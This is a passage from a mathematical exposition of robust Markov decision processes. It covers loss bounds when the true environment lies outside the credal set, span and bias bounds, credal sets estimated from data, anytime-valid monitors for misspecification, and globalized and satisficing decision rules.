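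Discontinuity can also mean that no model in the set attains the worst case. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) describes a process that starts in a state with reward 0 and leaves it with probability α per step. It moves to a permanent state with reward −1 with probability β, and to a permanent state with reward 0 with the remaining probability α − β. The set allows every α and every β up to α(1 − α). For positive α, the average reward is −β/α, which is −(1 − α) at worst. This worst case approaches −1 as α shrinks towards 0, but at α = 0 the process never leaves its starting state and the average is 0. The robust value is therefore −1, yet no member of the set attains it, although the set is closed, bounded and convex.

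### A chance of recovery

Now let the collapsed process start running again with probability ρ per step. In the long run, collapses and recoveries balance, so if x is the share of time spent running, then xθ = (1 − x)ρ and x = ρ/(θ + ρ). This is also the average reward. When C contains only θ = 0 and the true value is δ, the loss is δ/(δ + ρ), which is at most δ/ρ. With ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the loss is 0.091 and the bound is 0.1.

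The discounted loss per step, starting from the running state, is

γδ/(1 − γ + γ(ρ + δ)).

The table gives this loss for δ = 0.01.

| Recovery probability ρ | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.076 | 0.332 | 0.476 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.497 | 0.909 | 1 |

A collapse keeps reducing value until the process recovers or discounting makes further losses negligible. If recovery typically takes ten steps, the loss is nearly the same whether the decision-maker looks 1,000 steps ahead or forever. If the process never recovers, only discounting limits the loss, and the bottom row repeats the tight bound from the earlier chain. A discount factor close to 1 therefore makes a robust policy fragile only when the process can't recover from a collapse.

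### The exact difference in value

The same dependence on recovery shows up in general if one keeps the simulation lemma exact for longer before bounding anything. Let P be the true transition matrix under the robust policy and V its true value. Let P′ and V′ be the same quantities in the nearest member of C. With correct rewards, subtracting the two Bellman equations as in the proof of the simulation lemma gives

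V′ − V = γ(P′ − P)V′ + γP(V′ − V).

Moving the last term to the left and inverting I − γP gives

V′ − V = γ(I − γP)⁻¹(P′ − P)V′.

The inverse is the sum of γᵗPᵗ over all t, which Grand-Clément also uses to write the value of a fixed policy. It counts discounted visits, as in Jamieson's formula for the engine problem, but the two environments swap roles, so the visits here occur in the true environment and the values come from the model, where a planner can compute them.

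Write d(s) for the true discounted visits to state s, τ(s) for the transition error there, and span(V′) for the highest state value minus the lowest. The error at s changes the expected value of the next state by at most τ(s) · span(V′). Since the visits add up to 1/(1 − γ),

V′ − V ≤ γ · span(V′) · Σ d(s)τ(s) ≤ γτ · span(V′)/(1 − γ).

Replacing the span with R/(1 − γ) gives the linear bound. In the recovery example at γ = 0.99, with ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the linear bound on the total loss is 99. Here R/(1 − γ) is 100, but the span of V′ is only 9.17, and using the span lowers the bound to 9.08. The actual loss is 8.33.

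The sum over visits gives a tighter bound when the model is poor only in states the policy rarely visits. Suppose τ(s) is 0.2 in states that make up 1 per cent of the discounted visits and 0.001 everywhere else. The weighted average is about 0.003, so the bound is about 67 times smaller than it would be with τ = 0.2 in every state.

But the visits are counted in the true environment, and the model can be badly wrong about them. Suppose the model has θ = 0 and ρ = 0.1, while the true values are θ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05. Under the model, the process never visits the collapsed state, so weighting by the model's visit counts would ignore the error in ρ. In the true environment, the process spends a sixth of its time in that state. The average reward falls from 1 to 0.833, and exactly half of that loss comes from the error in the recovery probability ρ.

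A planner who does not know which member of C is nearest can use the largest span over the set. If C is rectangular, it is easier to use the span of the robust value function v, which the planner already has after solving the robust problem. The earlier argument for Wasserstein balls also works with total variation, and it bounds the shortfall by γτ · span(v)/(1 − γ), where τ is the distance from the set.

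### What keeps the span small

Suppose a process starting in its worst state takes T steps on average to reach its best one. It loses at most R in reward per step of delay, so the span is at most RT, whatever the discount factor. In the recovery example, T is 1/ρ, or 10 steps.

The mixing rate, which is how quickly a process's state distribution stops depending on its starting state, gives another bound on the span. If the state distributions from any two starting states are within total variation distance βᵗ of each other after t steps, the expected rewards at that step differ by at most Rβᵗ, so the span is at most R/(1 − γβ). In the recovery example, β = 1 − θ − ρ. With θ = 0, ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 9.17, which equals the exact span.

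As γ approaches 1, differences in value turn into differences in bias. The bias of a state is the expected total by which rewards exceed the long-run average when the process starts there. Ortner (2024), in *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes*, restates and proves a bound from earlier joint work: if two chains have the same rewards, their average rewards differ by at most

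τ · span(bias).

Only the chain whose bias enters the bound must be unichain, meaning that it has a single group of states to which it keeps returning. This is convenient for a near miss, since only the member of the set has to satisfy the condition. With ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which equals the δ/ρ found above. Without recovery, the model with θ = 0 has two such groups, "running" and "collapsed", so the bound doesn't apply.

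Ortner also expresses the bias in terms of travel times. Up to a constant, the bias of state i is minus a sum over all other states j. Each term in the sum is the product of the long-run share of time spent in j, the reward in j, and the mean number of steps from i to j. For the recovery model, this gives 0 for "running" and −(1 × 1 × 10) = −10 for "collapsed".

Statisticians have long studied how far a chain's long-run distribution moves when its transition matrix changes, which is the same sensitivity without rewards. Cho and Meyer's bound, which Ortner derives as a special case, limits the change in one state's long-run share to τ times that share times the longest mean time to reach the state. For "running" this limit is again 0.1. Hunter's 2006 bound, which *The Role of Kemeny's Constant in Properties of Markov Chains* (2012) repeats, covers the whole distribution and limits its movement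 in total variation to (K − 1)τ, where K is Kemeny's constant. K is the mean time to reach a state drawn at random from the long-run distribution, counting a full return trip if the draw is the starting state, and it is the same from every start.

Ortner states Hunter's bound with half that constant, but the proof supports only the full constant, and the recovery example violates the halved bound. With ρ = 0.1, raising θ from 0.05 to 0.06 moves the long-run distribution by 0.042. Since K − 1 is 6.67 here, the bound is 0.067 with the full constant and 0.033 with half of it.

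Kemeny's constant can exaggerate the sensitivity of large systems. A chain with m states has K of at least (m + 1)/2, and if it draws its state afresh at every step, K = m. With 1,000 states, Hunter's factor is then 999, although the chain's long-run distribution moves by at most τ. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (2016) gives another example in which bounds of this type become trivial as the chain grows. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies the smallest constant that works for every perturbation of a given chain, assuming that both the original and perturbed chains can get from any state to any other and have no fixed period. This constant equals the largest bias span that any rewards with a range of 1 can produce. The span is therefore the right measure for average rewards, and it may be smaller than this constant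 for particular rewards.

### Robust problems with average reward

For a closed, bounded and rectangular set, much of the discounted theory carries over to the average-reward case. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that at least one policy with the best worst-case average always picks the same action in a given state, and that the robust discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, converges to the robust average value as γ approaches 1. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) had proved this convergence under the condition that every policy and model in the set give a unichain process, which the later proof does not need.

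This convergence result applies to a fixed set and does not cover a true environment outside it. When C contains only θ = 0, the robust value of continuing is exactly 1 per step at every γ, so the limit is also 1, but any positive θ brings the true average to 0.

If only whole states vary independently, as in the lever example, the best policy under discounting can have a poor long-run guarantee even as γ approaches 1. This happens in the Big Match, a classic game that Grand-Clément and colleagues recast as a robust decision problem. At each step, the decision-maker can stop or continue. Continuing gives an average payoff of p. Stopping fixes the payoff permanently at 0 with probability p, and at 1 otherwise. The set contains every p from 0 to 1. A policy that never stops has a long-run average of 0 if p = 0. One that stops with the same positive probability at every step eventually stops,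 so its long-run average is 0 if p = 1. Flipping a coin once, and then either stopping or continuing forever, guarantees an average of ½. The best policy under discounting stops with probability 1 − γ at each step. Its discounted guarantee per step is close to ½ when γ is close to 1, but its guaranteed long-run average is 0 for every γ below 1.

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) gives the robust counterpart of the span bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the credal set is rectangular with total variation radius σ around a central model, and every policy gives a unichain process in every model in the set. Then the best worst-case average is at most σH₀ below the best average in the central model, where H₀ is the larger of 1 and the span of the central model's optimal bias. Some policy that is optimal in the central model also has a worst-case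 average within this margin. The recovery process reaches the bound. If the central model has θ = 0 and ρ = 0.1, and σ = 0.01, the worst model has θ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.09, and the average falls from 1 to 0.9.

H₀ can be misleading when the true environment lies outside the set. Yang and colleagues prove that the central and robust spans can take any pair of values from 1 upwards, so neither limits the other. Suppose the set fixes θ = 0 but allows ρ to be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19. The span at its centre is 10, so the loss from an error of 0.01 in θ would seem to be at most 0.1. But if ρ is really 0.01, the loss is 0.5. The robust span is 100, which gives a valid but uninformative bound of 1.

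A finite robust span needs an assumption about the whole set. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2025) states that one step of the worst-case Bellman equation shrinks the span of any difference between two value functions by a fixed factor below 1. It assumes only that, under every model in the set, the policy can get from any state to any other and has no fixed period. This assumption is too weak to guarantee that the span shrinks in a single step. For example, it holds for a chain that goes from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 1 or 2 with equal probability. But if two value functions differ by 1 in state 2 and agree elsewhere, one step leaves a difference of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so the span has not shrunk. A stronger condition that is sufficient is that the next-state distributions the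 set allows at any two different states overlap by at least 1 − β, for some β below 1. The robust span is then at most R/(1 − β), even without discounting.

When the long-run average depends on the starting state, the span of V′ grows like 1/(1 − γ) and the bounds above lose their advantage. Wang and Atia characterise robust policies for this case with two linked equations, one for the average reward and one for the bias. The average takes priority because, over a long enough horizon, even a tiny difference in reward per step outweighs any bounded difference in bias. Any finite solution gives the correct robust average and a policy that achieves it from every starting state. But for some closed and bounded credal sets, the equations have no finite solution, even though the robust average always exists.

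### Sensitivity to the discount factor

A robust value can also react sharply to γ itself. In the example whose worst case no model attains, Grand-Clément and colleagues compute the robust value per step, which simplifies to

−(1 − √(1 − γ))/(1 + √(1 − γ)).

The robust value is −0.82 at γ = 0.99, −0.98 at γ = 0.9999, and −1 in the limit as γ approaches 1. Its slope is about −1/√(1 − γ), which is unbounded near γ = 1, so the robust value is not Lipschitz in the discount factor. The value under any one model has a finite slope at γ = 1, equal to −(1 − α)/α if β is as large as the set allows. But the worst-case α falls from 0.091 at γ = 0.99 to 0.0099 at γ = 0.9999, which makes the slope for the worst-case model steeper.

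This is a different weakness from sensitivity to the parameter, because the objective changes while the set stays fixed, whereas a near miss changes the true environment. For any fixed γ below 1, B(h) still limits how much the robust value changes when the set moves by h. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) also separates the two problems, and uses Blackwell optimality to address the choice of discount factor. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it remains optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. The decision-maker then doesn't have to choose γ, but Blackwell optimality doesn't protect against a near miss. When C contains only θ = 0, continuing is Blackwell optimal against a safe option of 0.99, but it still averages 0 for any positive θ.

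Reaching that regime may also require raising γ very close to 1. For ordinary decision processes with three states, and rewards and transition probabilities of 0 or 1, the general upper bound that Grand-Clément and colleagues quote for the required discount factor is above 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. With a discount factor that close to 1, B(δ) is uninformative for any error large enough to measure. A bound based on the span can still be useful if the process recovers within a reasonable number of steps.

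## When the set is estimated from data

The bounds so far take δ, the distance from the truth to the credal set, as given, but a decision-maker who knew δ would usually know enough to choose a better set. Most sets come from records of past transitions, and Grand-Clément describes them as containing every transition model that is plausible given the data. Such a set can miss the truth by chance, because the sample was unrepresentative, or systematically, because the records describe a different system. We can use the data to bound the likely size of a chance miss, but not that of a systematic one.

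### Missing by chance

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the usual construction. For each state and action, take the observed frequencies p̄ of the next states in n recorded transitions, and include every distribution p with

‖p − p̄‖₁ ≤ √((2/n) · log(SA·2^S/f)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − f, the resulting set contains the true transition probabilities for all states and actions at once, and the robust value is then a valid guarantee. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) proves the same kind of guarantee for systems whose state consists of several variables, with a separate set for each variable's distribution.

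With two states, two actions, 1,000 transitions from each state-action pair and f = 0.05, the radius is 0.107, or 0.054 in total variation. Lowering f to 0.001 raises the total variation radius only to 0.070. The two balls have the same centre, so a true environment inside the wider one is at most 0.016 from the narrower one. The truth therefore lies more than 0.016 outside the 95 per cent set with probability at most 0.001. At γ = 0.9 and R = 1, B(0.016) is about 1.4, so the formula limits the likely loss from an unlucky sample as well as the probability of drawing one.

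The number of states matters much more than f. With 100 states and 10 actions, the same radius of 0.107 requires about 13,700 transitions from every state and action. Petrik and Russell argue that confidence regions are needlessly large because they are built to give a guarantee for every policy and every value function at once. The robust policy's guarantee only requires that, for each state and the action the policy takes there, the expected robust value of the next state is no higher under some distribution in the set than under the true distribution. A set can meet this condition without containing the true distribution, just as the one-shot bet kept its guarantee when the true p was 0.63. Petrik and Russell's method adjusts the size and position of the set to meet this weaker condition.

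Another method builds the set from a Bayesian credible region, choosing the smallest ball around the average model that contains enough posterior probability. This can make the set much smaller when prior knowledge is good, but its coverage probability depends on the prior and the statistical model.

The shape of the set also affects how conservative it is. Ramani's 2023 thesis, *Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets*, compares sets that limit the error for each action separately with sets that limit a combined error over all actions in a state. The two kinds need different radii for the same coverage. With those radii, the separate limits are the least conservative in the family that the thesis studies, even though they let every action be at its worst simultaneously.

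### Data from a different system

In the earlier example, a process pays 1 per step until it collapses, with γ = 0.9. The true collapse probability is 0.06, but the only records come from newer machines, which collapse with probability 0.025. If the records contain 4 collapses in 160 steps, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to 0.05. The true probability is 0.01 above this interval, and the shortfall is 0.40. If the records contain 400 collapses in 16,000 steps, the interval runs from 0.0226 to 0.0274. The distance is then 0.033, the robust value is 8.02 and the shortfall is 1.53. Collecting a hundred times as much data almost quadruples the shortfall because the interval narrows around the newer machines' collapse probability.

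Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, bounds the regret in this situation. The next state is a known function F of the current state, the action and a random disturbance, such as the demand in an inventory problem. Disturbances are independent and identically distributed across steps. Their distribution in the true system, μ_true, is unknown and hard to sample. The planner has a proxy system that is identical except that its disturbances follow another unknown distribution, μ. The planner draws N disturbances from the proxy, takes all distributions within a radius ε of the samples' empirical distribution, computes the robust policy for that set and runs it in the true system.

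Ramani's Theorem 7 says that the policy's regret in the true system, from every starting state, is then at most

(2ψ(ε) + β(μ_true, μ)) · Δ/(1 − γ),

unless the sample's distribution happens to be further than ε from μ.

Here β is the bounded Lipschitz metric. It is the largest difference between a function's expected values under the two distributions, taken over all functions whose largest absolute value and Lipschitz constant add up to at most 1. β is small if the distributions differ in only a little probability, or if the probability has to move only a short distance. It never exceeds the Wasserstein distance or 2τ. For two point masses a millimetre apart, β is just under 0.001, although τ is 1.

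The function ψ converts the ball's radius ε, measured in the planner's chosen distance, into a bound on β. ψ(ε) is ε for the Wasserstein distance, 2ε for total variation and √(2ε) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The factor of 2 in front of ψ is needed because μ and another member of the ball can lie on opposite sides of the sample.

Δ converts an error measured by β into lost value. Ramani works with costs between 0 and c_max. Let L_c be the most that the cost changes per unit change in the state or the disturbance, and L_F the same for the next state. The three terms in Ramani's definition simplify to

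Δ = c_max/(1 − γ)² + L_c/((1 − γ)(1 − γL_F)).

The first term, like the total variation bound, covers changes in probability. The second, like the Wasserstein bound, covers probability that moves a short distance, and it requires γL_F < 1. The theorem also assumes that the same actions are available in every state.

The term with ψ(ε) shrinks as data accumulate, because a larger sample lets the planner use a smaller radius with the same probability of coverage. For Wasserstein balls and distributions without heavy tails, the radius falls like 1/√N if the disturbance is a single number, and like N^(−1/m) if it has m ≥ 3 components. Halving the radius takes four times as many samples in the first case and 1,024 times as many with ten components.

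The term with β(μ_true, μ) contains neither N nor ε. It is zero only if the proxy's disturbances have exactly the true distribution, and samples from the proxy cannot show whether they do. Ramani cites a 2024 result by Wagenmaker and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no method can in general reduce the error below the mismatch between the two systems. The method Wagenmaker and colleagues propose does better by exploring the true system first.

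If the two systems are the same, Ramani's Theorem 6 bounds the regret by 2ψ(ε)Δ. Theorem 7 has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which brings the total to three powers of the horizon. The third power is avoidable. Suppose that the ball contains μ, and split the regret into three gaps:

- from the policy's true cost to the robust value;
- from the robust value to the best cost attainable in the proxy;
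- from there to the best cost attainable in the true system.

Theorem 6 bounds the middle gap by 2ψ(ε)Δ. For the other two, replacing μ with μ_true in one step of the Bellman equation changes the expected cost by at most β(1 − γ)Δ, since the robust value function and the proxy's optimal value function are both bounded and smooth. This error recurs at every step, so each of the two gaps is at most βΔ. In total,

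regret ≤ (2ψ(ε) + 2β(μ_true, μ)) · Δ.

The shorter bound is never larger than the bound in Theorem 7 if γ is at least ½. With c_max = L_c = 1, L_F = 0.5, β = 0.001 and unlimited data, the bound on regret at γ = 0.9 is 1.18 under Theorem 7 and 0.24 under the shorter bound. At γ = 0.99, the bounds are 1,020 and 20.4, although no policy can have a total discounted cost above 100.

Planning with the empirical distribution instead of a ball loses the cost guarantee, even when the proxy is perfect. Ramani gives an example in which, for every odd sample size, the policy's predicted cost has only a 50% chance of being at least its true cost.

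### Subtracting from the guarantee or enlarging the set

A decision-maker who suspects a mismatch of up to δ can either keep the robust policy for C and subtract B(δ) from its guarantee, or enlarge C to the set C_δ of all parameters within δ of C and solve the robust problem again.

Enlarging the set to C_δ certifies at least as much value as subtracting B(δ) from V_C. Every member of C_δ lies within δ of C, so by the earlier result on sets at a given Hausdorff distance, the robust values of the two sets differ by at most B(δ). The guarantee for C_δ is therefore at least V_C − B(δ).

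In the choice between continuing and taking a safe option worth 6.8, the credal set C is [0, 0.05] and the robust value is 6.897. For δ = 0.01, subtracting B(0.01) = 0.90 from that value leaves a guarantee of 5.997. Enlarging the set to [0, 0.06] instead lowers the worst case of continuing to 6.494, so the robust policy takes the safe option, which guarantees 6.8. This guarantee is higher by 0.803, of which 0.497 comes from computing the worst case of continuing exactly and 0.306 from switching to the safe option.

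| δ | V_C − B(δ) | Worst case of continuing over C_δ | Robust value of C_δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6.717 | 6.812 | 6.812 |
| 0.01 | 5.997 | 6.494 | 6.8 |
| 0.03 | 4.197 | 5.814 | 6.8 |
| 0.10 | below 0 | 4.255 | 6.8 |

The middle option, keeping the policy and recomputing its worst case, suits someone who cannot change a controller that is already running.

A higher guarantee can come with a lower actual value. If the true θ is 0, the safe option earns 6.8 instead of 10. Subtraction changes only the stated guarantee, so it loses no value if the suspicion is wrong.

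Enlarging C also takes more computation, since each new δ means solving the problem again, while the amount to subtract takes one multiplication to compute. If C consists of a separate total variation ball for each state and action, enlarging it only adds δ to each radius, and planning is no harder. But if the parameters are linked, C_δ may be too hard to solve, and the planner may have to use a larger rectangular set. That set can contain models further than δ from C, so the proof no longer applies. In the van example, the two jam probabilities sum to 0.4 and each lies between 0.1 and 0.3. If each may be off by another 0.01, adjusting the original guarantee gives an upper bound of 0.42 expected jams. A rectangular set that lets each probability reach 0.31 gives a bound of 0.62, so subtraction gives the better guarantee here.

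### Where a value for δ can come from

Both remedies need a number that the original data don't contain. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, show the difficulty for one-shot decisions. Their planner uses a Wasserstein ball of radius r around data from a source distribution and then faces a different target distribution. The bound on regret contains the distance from the target to the ball, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and a penalty for caution that grows with r. (The other terms don't depend on r.)

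As the radius grows, the penalty rises no faster than the distance term shrinks, because moving a distribution by one unit changes the expected loss by at most the same Lipschitz constant. The bound is therefore lowest when the ball just reaches the target. A planner can set that radius only if they know how far the target is from the source, and Li and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose it from training data alone.

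In practice the radius often comes from judgement. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) computes it from a range within which each input is likely to shift and the probability that the input stays in that range, both of which can come from historical data or experts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that many methods rely on heuristic or even arbitrary choices. Its own procedure sorts the training examples in each group along one dimension, holds out the top or bottom fifth, and picks the radius that gives the best accuracy for minority groups on the held-out examples. This tests the method against differences already present in the data, but the true environment may differ in some other way.

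Observations from the system where the decision will apply are more informative. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) compares a fitted model's predictions with outcomes that were not in its training data. If the model is right, a tenth of the outcomes fall below its predicted 10 per cent quantile, and likewise for every other quantile. Deviations from this pattern show where the model assigns too much or too little probability, and the method shifts and reshapes the whole ball to correct them. The radius needed for coverage can then shrink to zero as such data accumulate. Refitting a model of the wrong form leaves an error that no amount of data removes, so the radius needed for coverage cannot fall below a minimum.

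### When learning increases the distance

A learner who discards models that fit the data badly can end up further from the truth. Suppose each draw has two possible outcomes, with true probabilities (0.98, 0.02). The credal set contains two models of independent draws, one with probabilities (1, 0) and one with (0.8, 0.2). Their total variation distances from the truth are 0.02 and 0.18, so δ = 0.02.

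As long as only the common outcome appears, each draw multiplies the likelihood of (0.8, 0.2) relative to the nearer model by 0.8. But the nearer model gives the rare outcome probability zero, so its likelihood drops permanently to zero the first time that outcome occurs, which happens within 100 draws with probability 0.87. Only (0.8, 0.2) then remains, and δ jumps to 0.18.

This can change decisions. Suppose the choice is between a sure payment of 0.1 and a bet that pays 1 if the next outcome is the rare one. With both models in the set, the bet's worst-case value is 0, so the robust choice is the sure payment. After the first rare outcome, the worst-case value rises to 0.2, so the robust choice is the bet. The bet is really worth 0.02, which is a shortfall of 0.18 from its worst-case value and a regret of 0.08 relative to the sure payment.

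A stricter rule for discarding models could leave the set empty. If the learner drops any model whose likelihood is below 5 per cent of the best model's, 14 common outcomes in a row eliminate (0.8, 0.2), and the next rare outcome eliminates (1, 0). An empty set makes it obvious that something is wrong, unlike a set that still contains one bad model.

Berk (1966) proved the general result for Bayesian learning from independent observations. If the truth is not among the candidates, beliefs settle on the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which need not be the nearest in total variation. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) restates this theorem for candidates that give every outcome a positive probability, which excludes (1, 0). But the same reversal can happen without a zero. If the nearer model gives the rare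 outcome a probability of one in a million, its divergence from the truth is 0.178, compared with 0.153 for (0.8, 0.2), so a Bayesian still ends up with the worse model. If that probability is one in ten thousand, the divergence is 0.086 and the Bayesian ends up with the nearer model.

Bervoets and colleagues show that a more cautious learner can do better by moving only part of the way from the old belief to the Bayesian one after each observation. The fraction it moves falls over time, for instance as 1/n, and its predictions then converge to the best mixture of the candidates. In the version with one in a million, a mixture of about nine parts to one matches the truth exactly. Another rule also underreacts to evidence, by raising the Bayesian update to a fixed power, but it has the same limit as Bayesian updating, so slow learning alone isn't enough. A credal set can be repaired in a corresponding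 way by allowing any mixture of the candidates at each draw. The set then contains every probability of the rare outcome from 0 to 0.2, including the true one.

Some robust planners discard models as they learn. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) presents one for uncrewed surveillance aircraft. It starts with a list of possible threats at each location and drops those that observations make implausible. In simulations, it earned more reward and exposed the aircraft less often than a planner with a fixed set. Choi and Li assume that the true threat model is on the list, and their guarantee holds only while that model stays in the set. If the list contains only a close approximation of the true model, a single observation could remove the approximation, just as the first rare outcome removes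 (1, 0).

### Testing the set while the policy runs

Observations made while a policy is running come from the true system, so they can reveal that it lies outside the credal set. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that test whether these observations are compatible with the set. Each monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. Before each step it assigns a factor to every possible next state, and after the step it multiplies the score by the factor for the state that occurred. The factors must average at most 1 under every distribution in the set. If the truth is in the set, the score therefore does not grow on average, and an alarm triggered when the score reaches 20 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5 per cent, however long the run lasts.

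In the main example, an agent moves left or right along a line. Under the credal set, each move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. But wind raises the true probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left, so both lie 0.10 outside the set. For moves to the right, a monitor can keep a score that starts at 1 and multiply it by 1.1 after each success and by 0.4 after each failure. The expected factor is at most 0.995 for any probability in the set, but under the true probability the score typically grows by about 4.5 per cent per move and reaches 20 after about 67 moves.

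Smaller mismatches take much longer to detect. Suppose someone restarts the process from the earlier example after every collapse, and a monitor tests the set [0, 0.05] when the true θ is 0.06. Even with the best possible factors, 1.2 for a collapse and 0.989 otherwise, an alarm takes about 3,000 steps, including about 180 collapses. At θ = 0.051 it takes about 286,000 steps. The detection time grows roughly as 1/δ², while the loss per run shrinks only in proportion to δ, so the total loss before the alarm can be larger for a smaller mismatch. If the collapse is permanent and there is only one process, the monitor cannot gather this evidence.

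A monitor may also fail to raise an alarm because it tracks the wrong features. Kurečka and colleagues examine an earlier design whose factors depend only on the probabilities that the model predicts. If the agent goes left and right equally often, moves succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, matching the prediction at the centre of the set. The errors in the two directions cancel, so this monitor can't detect the wind. A monitor that learns separately about each transition can detect it in principle, but the agent has to revisit every position many times. When the agent chose left 90 per cent of the time, this design took about 2,100 steps on average to detect the wind, compared with 350 for a new design that could also use the agent's position.

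Tests of the monitors covered 925 combinations of environment and model, with up to 10,000 steps per run. False alarms stayed below 5 per cent wherever the set contained the true environment. The tests also included a reference monitor that was given the true probabilities. Of the runs in which it raised an alarm, the general-purpose monitor missed 5.0 per cent, the one based on predicted probabilities missed 15.8 per cent, and the one that learns each transition separately missed 21.5 per cent.

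Even an ideal monitor of this kind cannot detect every violation of a linked set, because it tests a rectangular one. If both bridges in the van example have a jam probability of 0.3, the guarantee on jams fails, but the monitor has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising an alarm.

An alarm alone doesn't show how large δ is, but monitors for successively larger sets can give a lower bound. Suppose that the monitors for [0, 0.05] and [0, 0.055] have raised an alarm and the one for [0, 0.06] has not. With 95 per cent confidence, θ is then above 0.055, so δ is more than 0.005. The confidence level stays at 95 per cent with several monitors if one counts only an unbroken series of alarms starting from the smallest set, because a wrong conclusion would require a false alarm from the smallest set that contains θ. The lack of a third alarm doesn't show that δ is at most 0.01, since the run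 may have been too short. An upper bound requires enough observations of every state and action that matters, and the running policy may avoid some of them.

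## Decision rules that price in distance from the set

The loss bound B(δ) grows with the distance δ at the same rate for every policy. In the choice between continuing and a safe option worth 6.8, that rate is γLR/(1 − γ)² = 90. Subtracting 90δ from both options' worst cases doesn't change which is higher, so the bound gives no reason to switch.

The safe option is worth 6.8 whatever θ is, but the value of continuing falls as θ moves outside C. Continuing is worth 6.897 at the edge of C, where θ = 0.05, and its value initially falls at a rate of 42.8 per unit of θ. The fall slows further out, so continuing is worth at least 6.897 − 42.8δ at every distance δ from C. This bound reaches 6.8 at δ = 0.0023. A decision-maker who wants protection when θ may lie further outside C than that should take the safe option, even though continuing has the better worst case over C.

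### Limiting how fast the guarantee may fall

Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, build each policy's sensitivity to conditions outside the set into the decision rule. They treat the set as the "normal range" of the data and require full performance inside it and a controlled decline outside. In their example, building a communication network to handle a rare surge as quickly as everyday traffic would cost too much, but the network should not drop the surge altogether, so the designer accepts longer delays within limits.

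In the terms used here, the designer fixes a number k and looks for the policy with the highest t such that

V(π, θ) ≥ t − k·d(θ, C) for every possible θ.

Ben-Tal and colleagues call this the comprehensive robust counterpart. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2020) explains that the later name, "globalized", refers to the same idea, and extends the idea to sets of probability distributions.

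A policy's highest possible t is the minimum of V(π, θ) + k·d(θ, C) over all θ. The table gives this value for continuing. The safe option has t = 6.8 for every k.

| k | θ that determines t | t for continuing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.8 or more | 0.05 | 6.897 | continue |
| 40 | 0.056 | 6.889 | continue |
| 33.3 | 0.072 | 6.8 | tie |
| 20 | 0.125 | 6.206 | safe |
| 10 | 0.222 | 5.056 | safe |
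| 0 | 1 | 1 | safe |

A small k makes the rule strict. At k = 20, continuing cannot guarantee 6.897, because at θ = 0.125 it earns only 4.71 and the rule allows a shortfall of only 20 × 0.075 = 1.5. At k = 0 the rule allows no shortfall and becomes the worst case over every conceivable θ. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that it becomes the ordinary worst case over C as k goes to infinity. If rewards are bounded and L is finite, any k of at least γLR/(1 − γ)² gives the same choice as maximin, because B(δ) holds for every policy.

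Every row of the table also gives a valid guarantee for the policy of continuing, and different rows are best at different distances. At δ = 0.1, the top row guarantees 2.62 and the row for k = 20 guarantees 4.21, while the actual value is 4.255.

The designer can also let k vary and maximise t minus a penalty for sensitivity. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit of k, the best guarantee for continuing has t = 6.873 and k = 38.0, which leaves 6.494 after the penalty. This equals the worst-case value of continuing when the set is 0.01 wider. The two calculations agree because the value is a convex function of θ, so a linear penalty on sensitivity is equivalent to enlarging the set.

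Ben-Tal and colleagues allow a separate k for each group of uncertain quantities, such as traffic within a country and traffic between countries. They also let the designer leave out physically impossible data, such as negative traffic. In *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games*, Ghosh, Sharma and Shukla (2019) apply the rule to a setting closer to the one here, a game between an attacker and the intrusion detector of a sensor network, with discounted costs and uncertain transition probabilities. They object that ordinary robust methods ignore parameter values slightly outside the set, and they prove that a globalized robust equilibrium exists when each player has finitely many actions.

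### Fixing the target instead

Few people have a value for k in mind, but many know what result they would accept. In *Robust Satisficing*, Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) therefore have the decision-maker choose an acceptable target T and minimise k subject to the same inequality, with T in place of t. They measure distance from the empirical distribution, but the rule works the same way with distance from a credal set.

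In the example, the rule selects the safe option for any target up to 6.8, since that option meets the target with k = 0. A target of 6.85 rules out the safe option and leaves only the option of continuing, with k = 36.1. No policy meets a target above 6.897.

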